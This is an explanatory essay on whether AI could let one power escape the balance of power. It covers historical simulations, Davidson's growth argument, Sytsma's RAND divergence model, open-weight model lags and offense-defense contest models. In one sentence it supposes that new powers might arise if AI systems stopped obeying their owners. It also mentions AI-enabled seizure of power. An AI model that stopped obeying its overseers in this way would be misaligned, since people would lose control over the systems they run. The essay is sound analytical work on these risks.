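where *g* measures how difficult the terrain and climate are. The first factor is the formula for the chance of victory from the discussion of coalitions, with decisiveness set to 1. The second allows for a war that nobody wins. On very rugged ground, where *g* is 2, two equal states each have a one in six chance of winning and the border stays put two times in three. The winner takes the hexagon, not the whole of the loser's territory. Hexagons on a border can also break away, especially if the terrain is difficult or the state has a long frontier.

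The researchers ran each version 30 times and measured unification by summing the squares of each state's share of a region's hexagons. This index is 1 when one state holds the whole region and 0.2 when five states hold equal shares.

| Version of the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Real terrain, climate and farmland | China approaches 1 by 1500, while Europe stays around 0.2 or lower |
| Real obstacles, equally fertile land everywhere | Almost the same |
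| Real farmland, no obstacles to conquest | Europe also unifies, a few centuries after China |
| No obstacles, equally fertile land everywhere | Both unify at a similar pace |

Either obstacles or the distribution of fertile land is therefore enough to produce the difference. Northern China has a large, productive plain, and a state that controls it has more resources than any other region. Europe's best farmland is scattered, with mountains and seas between several possible centers of power. Europe is also harder to hold together in the model. A state ruling all of it would lose about 90 hexagons to secession every 250 years, compared with 22 for a state ruling all of China.

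The model explains the pattern better than the timing. China's index passes 0.5 only around AD 500, about seven centuries after Qin's victory, although Qin controlled less of the south than later dynasties did. The simulated states have no alliances, reforms or bribes, so something like Hui's account may still be needed to explain why unification came when it did. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues did not simulate alliances, but they suspect that alliances would widen the difference between the regions. In their view, Europe had several centers around which a coalition could form, whereas in China a state facing whoever controlled the northern plain might see resistance as futile.

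Kaufman and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent effect of geography across their cases. City-states flourished on the flat land of Mesopotamia as well as in mountainous Greece. The Aegean Sea hindered Persia's expansion, but Rome used the whole Mediterranean for transport. These findings are compatible with the simulations if a barrier's effect depends on the technology for crossing it, since the model holds that technology fixed.

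### A balance that ended from within

The Cold War's bipolar system ended without a war between its two leading powers, so the cases of Qin and Napoleon do little to explain it. Soviet growth had slowed, military spending took a large share of output, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe depended on the threat of Soviet force. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev declined to use force to save them, and they fell within months. The Soviet Union then broke up, and by the end of 1991 its republics had become 15 independent states. Its large nuclear arsenal had protected it from invasion but did not help it keep its republics from leaving.

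Monteiro notes in *Unrest Assured* that the end of the Cold War surprised most observers, who had hardly considered what a world with one leading power would be like. Many then expected other states to balance against the United States. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that they would not, because the American lead was so large that no likely coalition could match it. He added that an alliance of several middling states lacks the unity of a single great power, and that any rising challenger would alarm its own neighbors first, since an ocean separates the United States from the other major states. Wohlforth expected this arrangement to be both durable and peaceful, since no other state could hope to win a contest for leadership.

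Monteiro disputes that unipolarity is peaceful but agrees that the United States had an enormous military lead. About twenty years after the Soviet collapse, it accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending, and its military research budget alone equaled 80% of China's total defense spending.

Scholars dispute whether that lead has lasted. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks still regarded the world as unipolar in 2023. They accepted that China was the only other plausible great power but thought it faced high barriers to catching up. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, Joshua Shifrinson argued that their own indicators showed unipolarity was over.

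On either view, no grand alliance brought down the United States in the three decades after 1991. This supports Wohlforth's doubts about balancing, but it is weaker evidence about a world in which one power could conquer the others, because Russia's nuclear weapons always ruled out such a conquest. Governments that don't fear conquest have less reason to form an alliance against it.

### What AI might change

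In these cases, whether a balance lasted seems to have depended on how hard it was to govern conquered people, distance, the spread of military techniques, and the arrival of new powers. It is hard to say which mattered most because several changed together. Qin, for example, had a better administration than Charles V, a more compact region to conquer, and no equivalent of Britain offshore. None of these cases included machines that could replace soldiers and officials, so the effects of AI have to be worked out from the mechanisms rather than inferred directly from the historical record.

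**Governing conquests** would probably become easier. Past conquerors needed local people to farm, pay taxes and staff offices, and those people could resist or refuse. AI systems could monitor a population, administer it in its own language and operate its factories. If most production were automated, the conqueror might hardly need the population's cooperation. In the example with seven states, a conqueror that keeps 80% of each conquest instead of 20% needs three conquests for dominance instead of five.

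There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Kaufman and colleagues describe an unresolved debate about whether conquering modern economies is profitable. A retreating government could erase its AI models and wreck its data centers, leaving little worth taking, and resistance movements would have AI too.

Less expensive government would also make existing powers less likely to break up. The Soviet Union might have survived if its leaders had been able to suppress separatism at little expense and without relying on soldiers who might refuse to fire. The same technology could therefore make conquest more rewarding and also prevent the kind of internal collapse that ended the last bipolar system. A balance might then last longer if its members could still defend their borders.

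**The effect of distance** would probably also weaken, at least on Earth. Messages already cross the world almost instantly, but governments still have to move and supply soldiers, and to rely on commanders they cannot closely supervise. Machines that needed no food or rest, directed by the same software used in the capital, would ease both problems. In the simulations, Europe unified once the obstacles to conquest were gone. But distance has protected aggressors as well as victims, because states have tended to leave balancing against a potential hegemon to its neighbors. If every power could strike every other, they would all have a neighbor's reasons to resist.

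**The spread of military techniques** could become faster or slower with AI. After Napoleon defeated it, Prussia needed about seven years to build an army that could help defeat him. A rival that obtained a copy of a leading AI model could use it much sooner, provided it had enough computing power. It would also need fewer internal reforms that threaten powerful groups. Kaufman and colleagues consider such threats a common reason states fail to imitate a successful rival. But a government can hide a model more easily than conscription or land registration, which neighboring states could see at work. A balance depends on whether rivals can copy an advantage before the leader can use it. Even rapid imitation would not guarantee one, since Qin's enemies had more than a century to respond and still lost.

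**The arrival of new powers** would very likely become rarer. The great powers already belong to one global system, so no outside power is left to join and restore the balance, as Russia and America once did. New powers would have to come from within the system, for example if a country broke up, a company escaped its government's control or AI systems stopped obeying their owners. A ruler with good surveillance could try to prevent all of these.

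The absence of outsiders also helps a balance in one way, because no outside power can conquer the system. The Greek states lost their independence to Rome, which began on the edge of their world, rather than to one another. But if one power in a closed system did subdue all the others, it would face no rival like the Parthians beyond its frontier. No empire has ever ruled the whole world, so the breakup of past empires is only weak evidence that a global one would break up too.

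## Whether one power could outgrow the rest

Davidson suggests that one country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone, but this depends on larger economies growing faster than smaller ones after AGI.

### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

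AGI and capable robots could change this by letting an economy manufacture workers. Today a country can spend its output on machines and buildings, but it cannot buy a larger population. If technology stood still, doubling both the machines and the workers would roughly double output, and growth would be fast but steady. But the new workers could also do research, so each doubling would improve technology and make the next doubling faster. Growth whose rate keeps rising is called superexponential. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

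A simple formula for such growth is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years that have passed, and *k* measures how strongly size speeds up growth. The yearly growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. If *k* is 0.001, a leader with an output of 25 begins by growing at 2.5% a year, and a follower with an output of 20 at 2%.

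| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 39.6 | 2,500 | 96 | 26 |

The leader's output takes 20 years to double the first time, 10 years the second and 5 the third. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, output would become infinite by year 40. That is impossible, so something must slow the growth before then.

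The follower in this example reaches every level of output ten years after the leader, but the leader's output grows by more and more in ten years. If the leader's output hit a ceiling at 2,500, the follower would catch up in year 49.6. Davidson accepts that such a ceiling would make the lead temporary, unless the leader used that lead to secure something lasting, such as resources in space. Davidson also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

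The argument works only if growth is very fast. In the example, the ratio reaches 3.5 only when the leader is doubling its output about every two years. Davidson thinks AI labor and physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

The formula treats each country as if it grew on its own. If countries trade extensively, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else went on trading, the other 75% would grow faster. A country that wants to outgrow the rest of the world therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with partners.

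Davidson finds it plausible that the leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. Multiplying the American share of 25% by eight would give more than 100%, so the comparison has to apply to the ratio between American output and everyone else's. An eightfold increase would take that ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. A bloc could start from a stronger position, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, but its members would have to trust one another not to split off later.

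Britain is an awkward precedent for one power outgrowing the rest. Even at its peak, it produced only around a tenth of world output, and the United States and Germany overtook it partly by adopting techniques that British firms had pioneered.

A bare majority would also achieve little unless growth became extraordinarily fast. Suppose *k* is still 0.001 and the world splits into blocs of 51 and 49 percent. The larger bloc is less than ten months ahead, and its output must be doubling about every 16 days by the time it is ten times the smaller bloc's. With a 60 to 40 split, the larger bloc is more than eight years ahead, and its output is doubling every five to six months when it reaches the same ratio.

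No country makes everything its economy needs, so leaving the world market would be expensive. Davidson guesses that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. A leader that began with more than half of the total would then still have more than half, because every country would lose the same share. But losses would probably differ a great deal between countries. If a leader with 60 units of output lost two thirds of them and the rest of the world lost only half of its 40, each side would have 20. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

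Davidson suggests two ways for the leader to avoid such a shock. It could reduce its trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while instead of falling. Or it could use the threat of leaving to negotiate terms that still let it outgrow its partners. The threat becomes more believable as growth speeds up. Under the formula, an economy of 250 that lost two thirds of its output would need eight years to recover, while an economy of 2,500 would need less than ten months.

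### Copying the leader

Technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's techniques to its rivals, is the part of the argument Davidson is least sure about. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technologies. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

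A leading power that wanted to keep its technology from rivals would have to block many routes at once. If it sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on that model's outputs. They can also buy chips, phones and robots and take them apart, hack its companies, or recruit spies. Smugglers already evade existing controls. Stewart describes trade data suggesting that they moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

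Trade would also tend to put the new factories in other countries. American AI systems might show workers in Germany how to build better robots with the machines they already have. The German firms might keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed for the work, but a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of it. In either case, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

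To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid some of the most profitable sales its companies could make. That would leave the country poorer than it could have been but raise its share of the world economy. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this as things stand, because companies would compete to sell abroad and many Americans would dislike a policy that impoverished other democracies. There are two exceptions. A small group that seized power might use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, and could then impose whatever restrictions it liked. Or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries together by extending their present controls on AI chips. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology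 from spreading.

Such an effort might be less necessary if the leader's AI were far ahead. Suppose it develops new products 100 times as fast as human engineers would. A rival whose human engineers need a year to reverse-engineer a product will by then be a century of ordinary progress behind. But if the rival's AI is nearly as good, copying should speed up too, and it should remain easier than inventing because it starts from a finished product. How well diffusion protects a balance therefore depends heavily on how good the followers' AI is.

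### Could a company do it alone?

Davidson also thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one AI company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, then protect it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labor, adjusted for quality.

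Cognitive labor produces little without machines to direct, so the company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital. It could not buy that much, because the world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, and even $1 trillion a year is more than the US government spends on physical capital. The company would instead have to acquire some capital and use it to build more before a competitor caught up with its AI.

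Davidson imagines that one power acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has. If it doubles once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it grows to only about $1.7 trillion and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. Davidson originally bet against monthly doubling for this reason. According to a later note in the essay, success is more plausible than that because the relevant moment comes after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when much better AI might make physical capital double faster.

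A company could refuse sales that helped its rivals more easily than a country could, because a government has to restrain many firms that all want to make such sales. But the company would have a bigger disadvantage, because a government could shut it down or take it over. The government would have more reason to do so as the company's industrial strength grew and made it a potential military threat.

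No company currently has the monopoly it would need to outgrow the rest. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, with a Google model close behind. The next month, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a new record.

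### A model of widening gaps

Davidson's formula has a single kind of output and no diffusion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, models the gaps between a leading bloc and a following one in more detail. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which feedback within the economy keeps widening the leader's advantage until nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time to matter. The definition covers only resources, so a leader with such an advantage might still be unable to force its will on anyone.

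Sytsma tracks three gaps. The technology gap, *x*, concerns how good each bloc's AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, concerns how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy, and the hardware gap, *h*, concerns how much computing infrastructure it has. Each is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

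change in *x* = φ + λ<sub>x</sub>*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = ξ + λ<sub>z</sub>*z* + ρ*x* − τ × (the excess of *z* over *h*, if any)

change in *h* = ψ + λ<sub>h</sub>*h* + μ*y*

The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start that later fades. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. The technology gap tends to close if λ<sub>x</sub> is negative, for example because the follower copies the leader, and tends to widen if λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, because better AI helps the leader develop still better AI.

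The other terms connect the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), and better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). Hardware limits both effects, since a bloc cannot run AI on chips it doesn't have, and τ measures how strongly a shortage holds deployment back. A richer bloc can buy more hardware (μ). The income gap, *y*, depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity and hardware is plentiful, *y* equals *x* + *z*.

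In that simple case, the blocs converge if two conditions hold:

λ<sub>x</sub> + λ<sub>z</sub> < 0 and λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> > βρ.

Suppose λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are both −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by a little under a fifth a year on its own. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the leader's advantage fades. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, and the advantage grows without limit because each gap widens the other faster than it would close on its own. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

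A shortage of hardware slows the leader but doesn't guarantee convergence, because the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware than the follower can afford. When capital adjusts quickly but hardware is scarce, this feedback loop alone produces divergence if βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ). For example, if λ<sub>x</sub> is −0.15, λ<sub>h</sub> is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the blocs diverge whenever β is above 0.45.

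### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, and some have no historical precedent. Sytsma therefore ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it began to fade, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly, which makes eight combinations with 500 runs each. The shortest and longest head starts gave these results after 20 years:

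| Head start | Capital adjusts | Converging | Diverging, with less than a hundredfold income gap | Hundredfold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Across all eight combinations, 20 to 24% of runs converged, and 39 to 62% produced a hundredfold gap. The leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to go from equality to a hundredfold gap in 20 years. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly affected how many runs converged. In the runs that diverged less, the leader's income averaged only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years, so most of them would have looked like ordinary competition.

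Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a self-reinforcing technology gap. These runs took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. In 80 of the others, the main cause was that the leader reinvested its income in hardware. The development flywheel was the main cause in only two, because growing deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage.

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap if it waited to act until the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with other measures to slow the leader's research and hardware construction. Another, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Each policy had weak, medium and strong versions.

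| Policy | Gaps averted when the technology gap feeds itself | Gaps averted when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Medium full-stack denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Medium ecosystem containment | 1% | 15% |
| Strong ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

When the technology gap was self-reinforcing, acting earlier helped, and strong denial that started early averted about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength. That is less clear when the gap is not self-reinforcing, because strong denial then worked about three times as often as weak denial, even when it started late.

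### How much the assumptions decide

These percentages depend on how often the random draws made the technology gap self-reinforcing, so they don't estimate how likely dominance is, as Sytsma also warns. Sytsma drew λ<sub>x</sub> from the range −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, and about 62% of that range is positive.

A positive λ<sub>x</sub> always leads to divergence in this model. In the simple case, λ<sub>z</sub> is negative throughout Sytsma's range, so λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> is also negative and can't be greater than βρ. The runs that converged must therefore all have come from the 38% of draws where λ<sub>x</sub> wasn't positive, and a little over half of those converged. A reader who is confident that technology gaps tend to close should therefore think convergence somewhat more likely than not, even if they accept the rest of the model.

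The same applies to hundredfold gaps. About 78% of the runs with a positive λ<sub>x</sub> produced one, compared with 5 or 6% of the rest. Someone who put the chance of a self-reinforcing gap at one in five, and changed nothing else, would expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time instead of 51%.

The upper end of the range is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed becomes a lasting gap after rivals have copied what they can. The result is 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50. But the quarter is a guess about diffusion, which Davidson found hardest to judge. If the share were only a twentieth, the result would be about 0.1. The calculation also gives the speed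 at which the gap would widen, whereas λ<sub>x</sub> measures how much that speed rises with each unit of gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

High values of λ<sub>x</sub> have absurd consequences if we take them literally. With λ<sub>x</sub> at 0.50 and a starting lead of 65%, the technology gap would pass a hundredfold in less than five years, even without any other feedback. After 20 years, the ratio would have almost 4,800 digits. Any real gap would run into limits long before that. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the leader's advantage would stop growing at some very large but finite level.

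The policy results also partly reflect assumptions. Medium full-stack denial lowers λ<sub>x</sub> by 0.04, but the positive draws go up to 0.50, so the policy could make only about one in twelve of them negative. It is unsurprising that it usually failed. A policy that stopped half of the leader's research would look very different. It is hard to see, though, how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose strict controls on the leader's chips, unless it or its allies made something the leader could not replace. The 68% success rate for medium denial also comes from only about 80 runs.

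The model has only two blocs and no armies, which is its most important omission for judging whether a balance could last. Third parties cannot join the weaker side, as they should under balancing theory, and the follower cannot use force. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and that it does what its operators want. The model is most useful for identifying what to watch, especially whether the technology gap closes by itself.

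### How large the gaps are now

A rough measure of diffusion is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed models, which companies sell access to. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

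Other measures give somewhat longer lags:

| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capabilities, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capabilities, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Offensive cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

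The October cybersecurity figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The institute's figure is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which adds that the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has broadly held since July. On three simulated networks in AISI's latest tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model released in June.

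How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they trail by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, deliberately or not. By contrast, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites an index on which Kimi scored 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

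These lags are an imperfect measure of the gap between powers. A country whose companies publish nothing could still have good models, and Moonshot offered paid access to Kimi about two weeks before it released the weights. Raschka points out that leading companies may also have stronger models they haven't released. If the leader kept its best AI to itself, the public lag would understate its lead.

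None of these figures shows the lag growing rapidly. But if progress is speeding up, the gap in ability can widen even while the lag in months stays constant, as it did with the ten-year lag in Davidson's formula. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind. An earlier estimate put them three months and about 7 points behind on its index, compared with four months and 8 points since January 2026.

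The difference in hardware is much larger. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, and the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. Chinese developers are only months behind with about a seventh of the hardware, which suggests that techniques still spread quite easily. It may also mean that Chinese companies use a lot of computing power in other countries. If hardware becomes more important than ideas, the American lead could grow even while techniques continue to spread.

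Evidence on whether AI improves itself is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a new training technique. Their attempts were compared with a method that people had recently invented, unknown to the models, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human-invented method's improvement.

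AI can still speed up research without inventing such methods by itself. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this equals a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, and now expect AI to outperform the best human researchers sometime in 2027. METR also saw no sign yet of bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

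This makes a self-reinforcing technology gap more plausible but does not prove that one would form. Followers can also use AI in their research, and the gap between the blocs widens only if AI helps the leader more than it helps the followers. If every developer's research ran twice as fast, they would all advance together. But a follower that stayed three months behind would fall further behind in ability as progress accelerated.

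How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast the economy is growing. If a follower's output always equals what the leader's was three or six months earlier, the leader's advantage is as follows:

| Leader's output doubles every | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| month | 8 times | 64 times |

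Followers' economies would probably lag the leader's by longer than their AI models do, because factories take time to build. But if physical capital doubles about once a year after AGI, as Davidson expects, a coalition of followers could easily match a leader that is a few months ahead. If it doubled every month, a leader with the same head start would outweigh several followers of equal size, unless they had also learned to copy much faster.

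## How the ease of attack affects a balance

Sytsma's two blocs have no armies, so the leader can't use its wealth to conquer the other. If they had armies, whether it could would depend partly on how hard it is to attack. If it takes ten times the resources to capture a province as to hold it, a power with a third of its rival's resources may be quite safe. But even equal powers are in danger if capturing a province takes fewer resources than holding it.

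### Measuring the offense-defense balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis made the relative ease of attack and defense central to the study of war in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because every army then threatens its neighbors and the safest course may be to strike first. When defending is easier, states can protect themselves without greatly alarming others.

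Jervis used "offense-defense balance" to cover both how much a dollar spent on attack achieves against a dollar spent on defense and how much a state gains by moving first. Most later scholars use the term only for comparing costs. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined it in 1998 as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 billion worth of forces to beat $1 billion worth, the balance is 3 to 1.

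In peacetime nobody can see what an attacker would need to win, and a war shows only whether one particular attack succeeded. Germany failed to defeat France in four years of the First World War, then did so in six weeks in 1940. Tanks and aircraft may have made attack easier, or French generals may have sent their best troops to the wrong place. Glaser and Kaufmann dealt with this by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can. That separates the effects of technology from those of blunders, but it means analysts have to calculate the balance between attack and defense rather than measure it.

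Long-run data don't settle much either. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) relies partly on a graph of conflict deaths that shows no obvious trend over the centuries. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe (2024) replied that deaths do not measure the balance. An easy conquest may kill few people because the victims surrender, and a war that kills many may not change any borders.

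AI makes the estimate even harder. Outside observers can learn little about AI models from the data centers that house them. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its computers, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Both governments could then expect to win a war.

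Scholars also disagree about how easy attack affects the risk of war. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. James Fearon has suggested that an advantage for attackers might instead deter cautious leaders by making the results of war so unpredictable. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that states are best off when defense is much easier and worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is then expensive and the wars that do happen are large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be short and not very destructive. Such a war may be better for the people living through it, but it can still eliminate one of the powers. Very easy attack, though second best for welfare, may therefore be the worst condition for keeping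 several powers in existence.

### How much an edge is worth

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio suggests that an attacker wins for certain once it has enough forces. Economists who study conflict usually prefer a contest function, which converts the forces on each side into a probability of winning. The most common one appeared earlier in the discussion of coalitions. If A has forces *a* and B has forces *b*, A wins with probability

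*a*<sup>m</sup>/(*a*<sup>m</sup> + *b*<sup>m</sup>),

where *m* is decisiveness, written α before. The formula treats both sides alike. A simple way to add a defensive advantage is to multiply the defender's forces by some number. The last column below uses three, after an old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs a local advantage of 3 to 1 to break through.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | A's chance with 60 against 40 | A's chance if B's 40 count triple |
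|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 41% |
| 1 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 77% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.1% |

High decisiveness reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't necessarily favor attackers. A weak power with no defensive advantage needs luck, so it should want low decisiveness, while a weak power with a good defense should want high decisiveness.

This formula depends only on the ratio of forces, so 120 against 80 gives the same odds as 60 against 40. In another version, the odds depend on the difference. If A's lead of 20 gives it a 73% chance, doubling both armies raises the lead to 40 and the chance to 88%, so an arms race between unequal powers helps the stronger one. Complete disarmament cannot last under the ratio version, because a single soldier wins everything if the other side has none. Under the difference version, an unarmed side keeps some chance of success, and Caruso's *An Introduction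 to the Economics of Conflict* describes a model in which this makes complete disarmament possible. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that the difference version can lead to peace, submission, insurgency or war, and that better weapons cause conflict more often than they resolve it.

### When armed rivals can coexist

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Jack Hirshleifer (1995) used a contest function to work out when rivals with no authority above them can keep coexisting. His examples range from struggles between states to gang warfare in Chicago and elephant seals fighting over mates. In each, the contestants have to choose between using what they have and fighting for more.

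Suppose two powers divide 100 units of land, factories and other resources. Each uses a fraction *f* of its holdings for fighting and the rest for production, so its fighting strength is *f* times its holdings. Fighting then redivides the resources in the ratio of the two strengths, each raised to the power *m*. The new holdings determine the strengths in the next round.

If both powers spend the same fraction and one starts with 51 units, the result depends entirely on *m*. When *m* is 0.5, the leader has 50.5 units after one round and almost exactly 50 after seven. When *m* is 2, it has 52 after one round, 78 after five and more than 99 after seven, because each gain leaves it with more to spend in the next round. A balance can be stable only if *m* is below 1.

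Even below 1, the powers may fight so hard that little remains. If they spend different fractions, their holdings eventually settle at the ratio

(*f*<sub>1</sub>/*f*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>m/(1−m)</sup>.

At *m* = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so a power that spends 10% more than its rival ends up with 10% more resources. At *m* = 0.9 the exponent is 9, and the same extra spending leaves it with about 2.4 times its rival's resources. Each power therefore has reason to match the other's spending. If each chooses the fraction that maximizes its own output, given the other's choice, both spend *m*/(2 − *m*).

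| Decisiveness (*m*) | Share of resources spent on fighting | Output of each power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9 |

Hirshleifer's second condition is that each contestant's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive. If that minimum is 25 units, the balance fails once *m* exceeds two thirds, well below the level at which one side would start to take over the other.

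Adding powers makes the income condition harder to meet. With *n* equal powers, each produces 100(1 − *m*)/(*n* − *m*). At *m* = 0.5, two powers produce 33 units each, three produce 20 and five produce 11. Total production also falls, because the fraction spent on fighting rises from 33% with two powers to 44% with five. If each power needed at least 15 units to survive, at most three could coexist.

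When the conditions fail, Hirshleifer expects one of two replacements. One is hierarchy, in which either a single contestant wins or the contestants accept a common authority. High decisiveness leads most directly to hierarchy, since one side tends to end up with everything. The other is what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, as fish do in the open sea. Amorphy is hard to imagine among modern states. If incomes fell too low, some powers would more likely collapse and leave the rest with enough to live on.

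AI would probably relax the income condition. A power whose machines produced a hundred times as much per person could spend 90% of its output on arms and still support its population. Decisiveness would then matter more than poverty. But heavy arms spending could still be dangerous. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) shows that paying for deterrence makes a state value the status quo less. Other states then have more to fear from it and arm further, which makes the status quo worse for them too.

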